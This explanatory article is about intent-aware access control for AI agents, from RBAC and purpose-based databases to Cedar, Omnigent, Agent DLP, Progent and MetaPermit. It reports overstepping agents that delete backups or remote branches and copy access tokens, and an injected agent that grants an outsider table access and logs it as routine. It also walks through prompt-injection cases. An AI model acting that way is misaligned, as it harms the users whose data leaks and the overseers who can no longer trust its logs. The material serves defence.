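# Checking an AI agent's intent together with its data access: how joint access control works and where it fails

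## Why permission to act does not settle whether an action fits the task

Joint access control limits what an AI agent can do with the data and services it reaches. It allows an action only if the agent's permissions cover it and the purpose of the current task justifies it. Conventional access control checks only the permissions.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarize last quarter's customer complaints. The agent's account can read the complaint records. It can also export them, because staff use the same agent on other days to send files to an outside auditor. The agent reads the records, writes the summary, and then exports the full set. The database allows each operation because the account has the necessary right. There is now a copy of the records that nobody asked for, even though nobody stole a password and no software malfunctioned.

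### What roles and attributes leave out

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database query or an email service. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which the software around it runs. The call contains a tool name and its arguments, such as an export tool with a table and a destination. The agent's static permissions are what its identity or credentials allow it to do in any task, so they are the same whether the user has asked for a summary or an export.

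Static permissions tend to be broad because administrators who cannot predict an agent's steps have an incentive to permit all the plausible ones. As Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, users give an agent a goal and leave the steps to it, and the agent may discover which file or tool it needs only after looking at intermediate results. Zhou and Zhang also warn against confusing what an agent can invoke with what it may do. For example, a right to read a document need not include a right to send it anywhere.

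Role-based access control gives each job role a set of privileges, and an administrator assigns each user one or more roles. According to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalized the model in 1992, and by 2010 it covered most users in enterprises of 500 or more. If the complaint agent has the role of analyst, and analysts may read and export, the agent passes the check, whose only inputs are the role, the operation and the records.

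*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines attribute-based access control as granting or denying a request by comparing attributes of the requester, attributes of the object and environment conditions with a set of policies. The requester may be a person or a program, and environment conditions can include the time of day, the user's location or the current threat level. The guide gives the example of a rule that lets every nurse practitioner in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. Even with these checks, a nurse who opens a file to treat a patient and a nurse who opens it out of curiosity about a neighbor present the same attributes and get the same answer.

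The model allows purpose to be an attribute. Hu and colleagues note that only the rule language and the available attributes limit what such a system can express. A job title comes from a personnel database and the time comes from a clock, but a conventional system has no comparable source for a request's purpose. Auth0, which sells login and authorization software, describes the same gap in *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, where it says that neither model has a built-in concept of a task that begins and ends.

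Removing the export right would prevent the incident, but it would also block the export of the auditor's files. Creating a separate role for each kind of task leads to what Hu and colleagues call "role explosion", many ad hoc roles with few members each. A person or program would still have to pick the right role for each request.

### Two routes to an action nobody asked for

Prompt injection can make an agent take actions that its permissions allow but its task does not call for. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Auth0 describes a scheduling agent with access to a calendar, a chat service, email and a customer database. The user wants a meeting with the design team, but injected text adds a demand to send all customer contacts to an outside address. The agent does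 both, and its permissions cover every step.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces the weakness to the way language models process text, which doesn't separate instructions from data. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* explains that current defenses try to impose that separation on the models. The agency suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges manipulates into making a request on their behalf. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, though developers can fully prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

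An overeager agent goes beyond what the user authorized while pursuing the user's goal, with no attacker involved. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cite a case that OpenAI reported about its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The user had asked only that a job be kept alive, and the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists similar incidents at the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

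*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a failure of authorization. It defines an action as overeager if the user's prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorizes it, and it either changes something (a file, a process, a network connection) or reads from a predefined list of sensitive places. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two trash files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the backup. Across the whole benchmark, rates of overeager behavior ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the underlying model.

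The weak point in the definition is the word "implicitly", because deciding whether a tidy-up request covers an old backup takes judgment. Qu and colleagues can settle it because they write down *A* for each scenario before the test starts, but nobody does that for a live system.

The programmer Simon Willison also separates accidental damage from prompt injection, and worries more about injection. The two call for partly different defenses. A filter that looks for hostile text will miss an agent that oversteps on its own, because there is no hostile text to find. Comparing the proposed action with the task could in principle catch both, since forwarding contacts is not part of booking a meeting and a credentials backup is not obviously trash. Anthropic lists these two causes along with honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, and a model pursuing its own goal. It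 recommends blocking the action in all four cases.

### Purpose as a condition on data

Purpose checks are older than language-model agents. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) gives each piece of data a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones, both drawn from a tree in which general purposes branch into specific ones. Each request also declares a purpose. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li) extends the query language so that a query can read `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`. The declared purpose must be an allowed purpose or lie below one in the tree, and it must not be a prohibited purpose or lie above or below one. Suppose a customer's record allows "general purpose", the root of the tree, and prohibits "third party", a branch of marketing.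 A query for administration succeeds, but a query for marketing fails because marketing includes the third-party kind. The system also checks that the user's role allows them to declare the purpose in the query.

The check then depends on the declared purpose being accurate. Byun and Li considered three ways to establish the purpose of a request. Users can state it, which on its own requires complete trust in them. An administrator can register each application for one purpose, which doesn't work for applications that serve several. Or the system can infer the purpose from context, such as the user's department and the time of day, which is hard to do both accurately and efficiently. They chose user statements backed by role checks. However, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) observes that under role-based methods, a user in an approved role can still use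 the data for another purpose.

Agents make all three options worse. The requester is now a model, and text it has just read can mislead it about its task, so the purpose it declares is weak evidence. A general-purpose agent is also the extreme case of an application that serves several purposes. And the purpose arrives as free text, with no tree to match it against. In Auth0's example, "Schedule a meeting" might mean only sending a calendar invitation, or it might also include checking availability, booking a room and messaging the team.

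*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a database policy based on declared purposes with a mechanism that turns the current request into short-lived evidence for one bounded decision about an agent's action. This evidence does not prove that every later use of the returned data will respect a privacy purpose.

### Deciding at the moment of action

A policy engine is a program that applies fixed rules to a proposed action and returns a verdict such as allow, ask or deny. When the model writes a tool call, the surrounding software describes the call to the engine and holds it until the verdict comes back. Hu and colleagues call the part that reaches the verdict a policy decision point and the part that carries it out a policy enforcement point.

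Cedar, an open-source rule language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows what the rules can look like. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, designed it so that developers could keep access rules out of application code, where mistakes are easy to make and hard to audit. A request has four parts: a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource, and a context that holds further facts about the request. For the complaint agent, two rules would do:

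```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"complaints-assistant",
  action in [Action::"readRecords", Action::"exportRecords"],
  resource == Table::"complaints"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"exportRecords",
  resource == Table::"complaints"
) unless {
  context has purpose && context.purpose == "audit"
};
```

According to its documentation, Cedar denies a request if any forbid rule matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and denies it if none does. The agent can therefore read the complaints for a summary, since the permit rule covers reading and the forbid rule covers only exports. An export during the summary task matches both rules, so Cedar denies it. Deleting a record matches neither rule, so Cedar denies that too. Because purpose appears only in the forbid rule, it can remove permissions but not add them.

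The test `context has purpose` ensures that the forbid rule blocks requests that state no purpose. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, and reading a missing field is an error. Without the test, a request with no purpose would cause Cedar to skip the forbid rule, and the permit rule would then allow the export. Cedar's designers accepted skipping because otherwise one faulty rule could suddenly block every request in a working application. Redpanda's platform, which applies Cedar rules to agents, instead denies the request when a forbid rule fails with an error, according to its documentation, *Manage Access Policies*.

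Rules of this kind can also check the arguments of a tool call. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a rule that lets only one named user call a refund tool, and only for amounts less than $500. The requirement listed just above the rule is for refunds of "$500 or less", so a refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement but fails the rule. The error is harmless here, but it happened in translating a one-line requirement into code, with no attacker or language model involved.

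An engine like this is predictable. Cutler and colleagues guarantee that Cedar always terminates and always returns the same decision for the same request, data and policies. Text on a web page cannot change how it applies those policies. But the engine in the example only compares two strings, without checking whether `context.purpose` states the real purpose. If a language model filled in that field after reading a poisoned document, the engine will apply the rule to the attacker's version of the purpose just as it would to the manager's.

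### Stated intent, inferred intent and the grant

"Intent" has several meanings in this field. The stated intent is the purpose of a task as the user, the agent's owner or the agent itself wrote it down, such as "summarize last quarter's complaints". The inferred intent is a model's or program's interpretation of what the user wants. For that task, one interpreter might conclude that the manager needs a page of text, while another might decide that the manager would also want the underlying records attached.

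A grant is the part of the user's authority that the agent has for one task. In Silverlock's example from *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, one named agent working on one named task gets read access to three listed tables for ten minutes. A policy engine can enforce that grant directly, but it cannot directly enforce a request in ordinary language. Zhou and Zhang add that organizational policy limits the grant and that explicit approval from the user or a designated reviewer can expand it. Material that the agent retrieves can inform its choices, but that material does not gain authority to approve anything just by entering the agent's context.

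Systems that check intent differ in who states it. In the purpose-based databases, the person running the query stated it. In Auth0's design, the user states it in ordinary language. In Silverlock's, a person or system with standing authority writes a template once for each kind of task ("Reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel"), and every run starts from that template. A template gives an attacker fewer opportunities because the agent cannot negotiate its scope at run time. Templates suit nightly jobs much better than open-ended requests.

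They also differ in who interprets the statement. A label from a fixed tree needs hardly any interpretation. Auth0 proposes asking a language model, before execution starts, which of the available tools the request calls for, but concedes that inferring what a user meant to authorize from what the user says is an unsolved problem. Silverlock would let inferred intent inform a risk decision but not enforce a boundary, because an attacker can shape the inference through the same text that misleads the agent. Even without an attacker, an interpreter can mistake relevance for permission. Deleting old remote branches is related to a request to "clean up old branches", but Anthropic holds that the vague request does not authorize it, because the user may have meant only the local ones.

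Systems also differ in how precisely they specify which data an intent covers. Byun and Li's model can attach purposes to a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry. Auth0's basic grant specifies a tool, such as the one that creates calendar events, and needs an extra layer to specify a particular channel or file. If the complaint agent's grant specified only the reading tool, the agent could still read the payroll table if its static permissions allowed it.

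Even a grant tied to exactly the right table controls only the moment of access. Byun and Li state that they are not concerned with information flow, meaning where data goes after someone has read it. Information-flow control methods label data by origin and sensitivity and enforce those labels wherever the data travels. The two Cedar rules above do not do this. They would stop the complaint agent from exporting the records, but not from pasting every customer's name and address into the summary.

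## Declared purpose and inferred purpose in two commercial systems

Databricks, which sells software for storing and analyzing business data, makes Omnigent, an open-source program that intercepts an AI agent's tool calls. Before the agent starts work, a person approves a written purpose for the session, and Omnigent checks every call against it. Agent DLP, from the security company Bedrock Data, also checks what agents do, but it infers the purpose, so nobody has to write it down.

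### A quality check with one tool too many

Sinha and Zaharia, in *Permission isn't purpose*, demonstrate Omnigent on an agent that checks data quality. The agent opens a table, computes a few metrics and posts a short summary to a team dashboard. Its tools can read tables (`query_table`), post to the dashboard (`update_dashboard`) and give a user access to a table (`grant_table_access`). A quality check doesn't need `grant_table_access`, but the owner can't remove it because the agent also sets up data access on other jobs, such as when an analyst needs a dataset the agent has just checked.

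A user asks the agent to check the quality of the customers table and post a summary on the dashboard. An attacker can't tamper with the agent or its tools, but can add text to the table because outsiders fill in fields such as support notes and profiles. One field holds an instruction, disguised as a notice about an external audit, to give an outside address read access to the table.

With no declared purpose, the agent made the grant, which gave the outsider standing access to customer data. It then updated the dashboard and logged the grant as routine audit activity, so the access looked innocent.

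Sinha and Zaharia then declared the purpose of the session, which was to run the quality check and post a summary. They changed nothing else about the agent and repeated the attack. This time, Omnigent returned a verdict before each call:

| Tool | Does the agent's identity permit it? | Verdict under the declared purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `query_table` | Yes | Allow | The agent read the table |
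| `update_dashboard` | Yes | Ask | A person approved the post |
| `grant_table_access` | Yes | Deny | Omnigent blocked the grant |

The user still got the summary. The dashboard post went to a person for approval because it changes something, even though the user had requested it. The owner could change that verdict to "allow" by editing one line. Blocking the grant didn't require anyone to recognize the note as an attack. The agent was fooled by the note again, and the grant would also have been blocked if the note had been more persuasive, or if an overeager agent had decided on its own that the auditors would probably like access.

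The demonstration covers one attack on one agent, and once a rule denies a tool outright, the outcome is close to guaranteed. It is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but it gives little evidence about the harder step of turning a sentence about a quality check into the right verdict for each tool. That step was easy here because there were only three tools and one was plainly out of place.

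The verdicts in the demonstration also apply to whole tools, so a bare "allow" for `query_table` would cover the payroll table as well as the customers table. Omnigent can be more precise. Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja explain in *Innocent until combined* that a policy can inspect a call's arguments, for example to treat fetches from external and internal web addresses differently. Somebody still has to write that condition. Omnigent is in alpha, and Databricks' managed version is in beta and supports only the built-in policies.

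### Who writes the purpose and who can change it

In Omnigent, the agent can draft the policy from a plain-language description, and a human approves it before it takes effect. The agent never sets its own purpose silently during a run, because injected text could cause the model to declare a broad one. For an unattended agent, the owner fixes the purpose in its configuration at design time. For an interactive agent, a person describes the purpose when the session starts and approves the resulting policy.

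Sinha and Zaharia asked the agent to widen its own purpose so that it could finish the task, and it couldn't. They credit three properties, which Sinha and Zaharia, in *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*, describe in more detail:

- The agent has only two tools that concern policies, one to browse them and one to add one. It has no tool to remove, edit or disable a policy.
- A built-in rule requires explicit approval from the user before a new policy takes effect.
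- When several policies apply, a single denial wins, so a permissive new policy cannot lift an existing block.

The last property protects against a careless approver. If the injected note leads the agent to propose a policy that allows the grant, and the user clicks "approve" without reading it, the original denial still applies. Omnigent thus follows a narrowing-only rule, under which intent may reduce static permissions but never add to them. A careless click does matter when the verdict on an action is "ask", because the user's answer is then the only check.

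Databricks had earlier described a looser version in *Contextual Policies in Omnigent* (Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues), where the purpose comes from the user's first prompt. If the user asks for an update to a slide presentation, the agent can read and write that presentation, but Omnigent blocks it if it tries to use the code-hosting service GitHub. This is convenient because nobody has to approve a list of verdicts, but the policy has to determine what the prompt covers. GitHub is irrelevant to most slide decks, but perhaps not to one that reports on a software project. In their later post, Sinha and Zaharia say that Omnigent cannot infer a generic intent, because only the agent's owner knows which actions a task needs.

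A system can record an agent's declared purpose without enforcing it. In Microsoft's *Intent-Based Authorization*, a tutorial for the company's agent toolkit, the agent declares its own plan, and a person or an automated process approves it. The tutorial's payment agent plans to read a balance and transfer funds, but then tries to delete an account. By default, the toolkit allows the deletion, lowers the agent's trust score by 50 points, records the deviation and raises an alert. A stricter setting denies unplanned actions.

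A per-action check also misses harm that builds up across a session, since data can leak through actions that the purpose permits. Omnigent offers other policies that track what the agent has done and run alongside the intent check. In *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks*, an agent that reviews vendors reads documents and emails a summary to reviewers. An attacker has altered its checklist so that a copy also goes to an outside address. Sending reports is part of the agent's job, so checking only whether it may use the email tool would not help. The risk policy adds 30 points to a risk score for each document the agent reads and denies email once the score reaches 50. After two documents the score is 60, so the policy blocks the outside email.

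But so would the email to the reviewers, because the score depends on what the agent has read, not on who will receive the message. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge this indirectly when they suggest "ask" instead of "deny", so that a routine review of several documents waits for approval rather than failing. *Innocent until combined* has a similar weakness. Its policy denies outbound messages once a session has touched both private data and untrusted content. The post claims "no false positives" after trying a password-reset ticket that needs no private data. A support agent that must look up an account to answer a customer would be a harder test.

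### A purpose that software infers

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data heading somewhere it shouldn't go, and masks it or blocks the transfer. Bedrock Data launched a version for agents on July 30, 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Bedrock Data launches AI agent data loss prevention* that this version checked every request from an agent to a tool, and every response, against data access and regulatory policies. The company later added inferred intent.

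According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, Bedrock Data's Agent DLP now infers the business purpose behind a user's task. It compares the agent's actions across all tools and model calls with that purpose and the organization's policy, judging each action in light of the earlier ones and then reviewing the session as a whole. Security teams write the policies in ordinary language. The policies draw on labels that Bedrock Data's other software has already given to the company's data, such as health records, payment card numbers or source code. If Agent DLP finds that sensitive data is at risk, it alerts the security team, masks the data or blocks the action, depending on the policy.

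The session review is meant to catch data exposure that can't be seen in any single action. For example, an agent might collect a name, a date of birth and a medical diagnosis in separate steps, and each item may be harmless on its own. Agent DLP can mask one of the items so that all three are never visible together.

If the quality-check agent ran under this system, the software would presumably infer from the user's request a purpose such as checking customer data. Giving an outsider access does not serve that purpose and exposes personal information, so the software should block the action or raise an alert. Omnigent's user settled this in advance, but here the outcome depends on whether the software interprets the request correctly, whether the table has the right labels and whether the written policy covers grants of access as well as transfers of data.

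In exchange, nobody has to write a list of verdicts for every job. Bruno Kurtic, Bedrock Data's chief executive, told Help Net Security that in early deployments the riskiest activity often matched no existing policy. Omnigent handles unforeseen activity by denying anything the purpose does not permit. This is safe and suits a nightly data check, but it would repeatedly block a developer who uses a coding agent for open-ended work.

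A lot also depends on whether the inferred purpose can only add restrictions or can also remove them. Suppose a data rule would normally stop an agent from emailing customer records, but the software infers that the user wants them sent. If that inference is wrong, it leaks data in a system where inferred purpose can override the rule, but at most interrupts a task where it can only add restrictions. Bedrock Data promises that authorized work continues while exposure stops. That promise is compatible with either design, but only the design that never removes restrictions follows the narrowing-only rule.

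BigID (2026), another data security company, announced two related products on August 4. One sets what an agent can access based on the sensitivity of the data and the scope of the task, and adjusts that access as the task changes. The other compares the agent's behavior with its declared intent and flags actions that depart from it, even when the agent has permission to take them. A flag may reach the security team only after the data has moved. Adjusting access as the task changes also raises the question of who decides that the task has changed. BigID's evidence includes what an agent "says it's trying to do," which a hijacked agent could misreport.

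When Databricks, Bedrock Data and BigID announced these products, they gave no false negative rate (the share of actions a system should block that it lets through) or false positive rate (the share of legitimate actions it blocks). Anthropic, however, has published measured errors for the intent classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Bedrock Data's announcement includes testimonials from two customers, which are evidence that companies use the product but don't measure how often it is right.

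Before Bedrock Data added intent inference, Shimmin (2026) wrote in *Can Legacy Data Security Survive the Velocity of Autonomous AI Agents?* that the company still had to prove "at scale" that its data labels were accurate enough to avoid crippling agents with false positives. Shimmin warned that too many false positives would push developers to bypass security controls entirely. The article is otherwise favorable, and its publisher, Futurum, discloses that it works with many technology companies. With intent inference, the product can also be wrong about an agent's purpose.

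### Whether an inference should decide

Bedrock Data argues that access controls determine what data an agent can reach, but not what it does with the data afterwards. The complaint agent's export supports this argument. Sanjay Srivastava, the company's vice president of product, says security chiefs don't want a tool that blocks authorized work or policies that miss exposure. Other companies dispute whether a system should decide what to allow by inferring the user's purpose.

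Cloudflare's approach limits in advance what an agent can do, so there is less to judge. Silverlock's proposal places enforcement in the software that runs the agent's tool calls and in the network that carries its traffic. Each action must fit the agent's identity, its task and the protected resources it has already touched. A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes capabilities as the task proceeds, and the agent regains them only in a newly authorized task.

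Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that reconciles accounts every night. It collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It may also open a support case with the vendor for certain exceptions. The policy classes the settlement report as protected, so when the report arrives, the surrounding software removes the agent's access to the processor and to vendor support before letting the agent see it. Later, the agent reads an injected instruction in a ledger to attach the account history to a support case. The software rejects the attempt, and the network would separately refuse a direct connection to the same destination.

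Opening support cases was part of the original task here, unlike granting table access in the Databricks example. A check of only whether the tool fitted the declared purpose could therefore have let the call through. Cloudflare's design blocks the call without interpreting anything, because the rule depends on what the agent has already read. It would also block a legitimate support case at that point. Silverlock concedes that such broad rules will stop benign activity, and wants organizations to use those denials to refine the template for future runs. This example also only illustrates a proposal, so it has no error rates either.

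Guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, takes a similar position. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports on the chapter, which Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS wrote with three AWS specialists. "The model is never the control," they write. An instruction to show users only what they may see fails as soon as someone gets the agent to ignore it. They would limit each database query to the user's permissions and filter the results before the model receives them. They also want a policy engine, such as Cedar, to evaluate each tool call and deny by default. High-impact actions would need a person's approval whatever the confidence score, while low-impact actions with high confidence could run unattended.

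Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is only half of joint access control. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an AWS design in which sales and finance staff share one agent. Each employee's login token records their department and travels with the request, so the databases refuse requests for another department's records. Injected text can't override this check. But if a salesperson asks for one contract and the agent fetches every contract that the sales department may see, the databases allow each request. In the Databricks example, if the user had the right to share the customers table, the agent would have had it too.

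Engineers at Oracle have built a prototype that checks intent and company policy separately. Oracle A-Team's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* gives the example of a user who can read and delete files and asks for this month's sales report. The system ties the request to the user's verified identity, sets a time limit and locks it. If the agent then tries to delete the report, the action fails the intent check, although the user could have deleted the file directly. If the agent tries to read another team's private report, the action may pass the intent check, since the user did ask for a report, but a separate policy engine rejects it. If the system interprets a request too broadly, the agent can therefore do more than the user intended, but only within what policy allows.

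The positions are closer than the slogans suggest. Silverlock accepts inferred intent as one input to a risk decision and regards the Cloudflare proposal as compatible with Beyond Zero, a Google design that uses a reasoning engine for each authorization decision. InfoQ (2026) notes that smaller security teams considering Google's model face difficult issues with false positives and intent. The remaining disagreement is over what happens when the inference is wrong. A wrong inference can do limited damage if fixed rules already restrict the agent to three tables and one channel, but it can expose everything the agent can reach if the agent has broad standing permissions and no other controls apply. All of these companies, including Cloudflare and AWS, sell something that fits their answer.

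### Inferring intent or letting people state it

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes two ways to determine what a user intends. In the first, a language model compares a proposed action with the user's prompt and infers whether the user would want it. In the second, people express their intent directly by writing rules, approving individual actions or setting boundaries, such as which folders an agent may open. The two can work together, but Wang and colleagues consider human expression more fundamental because intent originates with the human.

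The review covered 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems in production and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. Of the 21 systems, 16 let users set boundaries, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran and 14 supported written policies. None used intent anchoring, the review's term for checking later actions against the user's prompt. The review treats this pattern of adoption as a natural experiment that favors human control.

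That inference is weak. Companies may have avoided intent anchoring because of its cost or delay, and the count of zero is based on public documentation, which may leave out internal checks. The count is also out of date. Besides Agent DLP, Google Cloud documents a service in which a language model checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and against rules in plain English. Both checks must pass, and the intent check is on by default. If a user asks for a calendar summary and the agent tries to send an email, the service rejects the call. Google says the service complements ordinary access controls and does not replace them.

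The other arguments for letting people state their intent don't depend on what companies had deployed by April. One is that prompts are imprecise. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files are off limits, and a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has, in a sense, authorized whatever an attacker put there. Some of the missing information is also known only to the user. A model can't tell from a request for a quality check whether the company has hired an outside auditor. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting agents ask for clarification raised task success by up to 74%. This argument holds however capable models become, although it supports asking at the right moment more than asking about everything.

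They also argue that a model judging another model can be manipulated by the same injected text. Designers can reduce this risk by restricting what the judge reads. Wang and colleagues reply that judges trained for narrow tasks lose accuracy on unfamiliar cases, which are often the ones that matter. A fixed rule that permits reading only inside a project folder has neither problem.

People are also unreliable at reviewing an agent's actions when they get too many approval prompts. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single request to restructure some code can trigger dozens of prompts, and Silverlock cites a Windows feature that asked for confirmation so often that users stopped reading. The "always allow" button reduces the number of prompts but permanently expands what the agent can do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no current mechanism combines strong security with a low burden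 on users. They propose approving low-risk actions automatically and asking questions at the start of a task, when the user is already thinking about what it involves.

They would also have models draft policies for people to edit, much as Omnigent does. The figures they cite suggest that such drafts need careful review. One system predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and another, AgentSpec, generated only about 71% of the constraints that its tasks required. In a system that allows whatever its rules don't forbid, each missing constraint permits something that should be blocked. Omnigent denies by default, so an omission in its draft would more likely interrupt the work, and the user would notice. A permission that is too broad, such as an "allow" for `query_table` that covers every table the agent can reach, is much easier to overlook.

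## Turning a task into policy rules: Conseca, Progent, CSAgent and MetaPermit

A general assistant keeps getting new kinds of requests, and nobody will write a policy for each. Four research designs use a language model for part of that work and ordinary software to decide whether to allow each action. In Conseca, the model writes a policy when the task arrives. In Progent, it also revises the policy as the agent works. In CSAgent, it helps developers prepare policies before any task arrives. MetaPermit uses the same few rules for every task, and the model only labels each tool call so that the software can apply them.

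To compare them, suppose Alice tells her agent, "Send forecast.xlsx to Maya." Maya is a colleague whose address is maya@work.com. While working on the task, the agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to send the file to an outside address instead. Alice's account can email anyone, so the agent's static permissions allow both emails. The rules below are examples written in each design's format.

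### Writing the rules when the task arrives

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe Conseca, a Google prototype for an agent that operates a Linux computer. The model that writes the policy sees the request, the tool documentation and whatever context the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype, that context includes usernames, email addresses, the date, and the names of files and folders. The model doesn't see the text of any email, so the hidden instruction can't reach it. For Alice's request, it might write:

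```
send_email: can execute
  recipient  matches  ^maya@work\.com$
  attachment matches  ^forecast\.xlsx$
  reason: Alice asked to send this file to Maya.
delete_email: cannot execute
  reason: This task does not involve deleting email.
```

A short program then compares each command with these patterns. The outside address doesn't match, so the program denies the command, however persuasive the hidden text was. It returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

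Which data the developer trusts affects both accuracy and safety. If the model can see the address list, it can write a rule that allows only Maya's address; otherwise it might have to allow every address at the company. But Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address could contain malicious instructions. File names carry a similar risk, since outsiders often choose the names of the attachments they send.

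Conseca also has trouble with a request such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email". The right permissions depend on the email, which the model can't read.

Progent handles such requests by changing the policy during the task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write each rule as a verdict, a tool name and conditions on the arguments. For Alice's request, the rule would be:

```
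allow send_email when {
  to == "maya@work.com" and attachment == "forecast.xlsx"
}
```

As in Cedar, a call that matches no rule fails, and "forbid" overrides "allow". The model writes the first policy from only the list of tools and Alice's request, which gives Maya's name but not her address. It could first allow only a search of Alice's contacts, then add the email rule once the search returns Maya's address. Or it could allow email to anyone at first and restrict the recipient later.

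Progent applies a policy change automatically if it narrows the policy. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Progent compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. Adding the email rule after the contact search is an expansion, while restricting "anyone" to Maya is a narrowing.

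The model needs to read tool results to propose useful policy changes, but those results may contain an attack. Progent therefore first asks the model whether a given tool call could justify an update, without showing it the result. The model sees the result and drafts a new policy only if it answers yes. If the hidden text tricks the model into adding the outside address, the solver reports the change as an expansion, and a person can refuse it.

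This guarantee protects the user only as far as the initial policy does. Suppose that policy allows email to anyone, and the hidden text leads the model to restrict the recipient to the outside address. The solver would correctly classify the change as a narrowing, and Progent would apply it without asking for approval. The attacker would gain no new permission because the initial policy already allowed email to that address.

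Organizations can also add permanent rules, which Progent checks before the rules for the task. A permanent "forbid" always holds, as a narrowing-only design requires, but a permanent "allow" skips the task's rules. Shi and colleagues permanently allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in one of their main tests, so that test provides little evidence about whether Progent can keep an agent from reading more than its task needs.

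### Preparing policies before any task exists

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, argue that writing policies during a task is slow and unreliable. They had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness set to zero. The policies' average similarity was only 0.76. Similarity in structure was fairly high, at 0.91, but similarity in meaning was only 0.60.

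In CSAgent, developers prepare the policies with a model's help and ship them with each application. The system sorts functions into three levels. Normal functions, such as reading the system time, are always allowed. Dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, need the user's explicit authorization. Conditional functions, such as sending email, are safe only in some circumstances, so the model predicts why a user might want each one and writes rules for each intent. For email, the intents include writing a new message, sending a saved draft and replying automatically. One rule for automatic replies is that they must not contain sensitive information.

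Nobody knew about Maya when the developers wrote the policy, so the rule has to refer to whatever the user names:

```
send_email (conditional)
  intent: compose_send
    recipient  in  recipients named in the request
    attachment in  files named in the request
```

Gong and colleagues' example policy for this intent has one rule on recipients and another requiring the email's content to be final. It has no rule on attachments, so unless the developer adds one, the policy would let the agent send Maya the payroll file.

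When Alice makes her request, a model picks the matching intent from the prepared list and extracts details such as the recipient's name. An operating-system service then checks each function against the policy for that intent. If no prepared policy fits, the service asks the user or tells the agent to replan. The service relies on the agent's software to request a check before each action, so Gong and colleagues must assume this software is trustworthy.

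### Labelling each call for a fixed set of rules

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, don't have a model write any rules. Instead, a model gives each proposed call five labels, choosing each from a short list. The last two columns show the labels we would expect for the email Alice wanted and for the one the attacker wanted:

| Attribute | Possible values | To Maya | To the outside address |
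|---|---|---|---|
| `intent_is_action` (does the user want something done?) | true, false | true | true |
| `intent_clarity` (is the goal clear?) | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | clear | clear |
| `intent_risk` (could it cause lasting harm or expose private data?) | high, low | high | high |
| `intent_tool_alignment` (does the tool serve the goal?) | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | direct | direct |
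| `intent_input_alignment` (does the request justify the arguments?) | aligned, misaligned | aligned | misaligned |

For tool alignment, "direct" means that the tool does what the user asked for. Looking up Maya's address would be a "prerequisite", and a "supporting" call would be useful but not necessary. A policy engine then goes through nine rules in order and applies the first that matches:

1. Deny if the user did not ask for an action.
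2. Deny if the goal is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool is misaligned.
4. Deny if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Deny if the goal is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Deny if the tool is only supporting and the risk is high.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the goal is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else.

Rule 4 denies the email to the outside address. The email to Maya passes the first six rules and doesn't qualify for rule 7 because the risk is high, but rule 8 allows it. Both calls use the same tool, so a check of the tool alone could not have told them apart.

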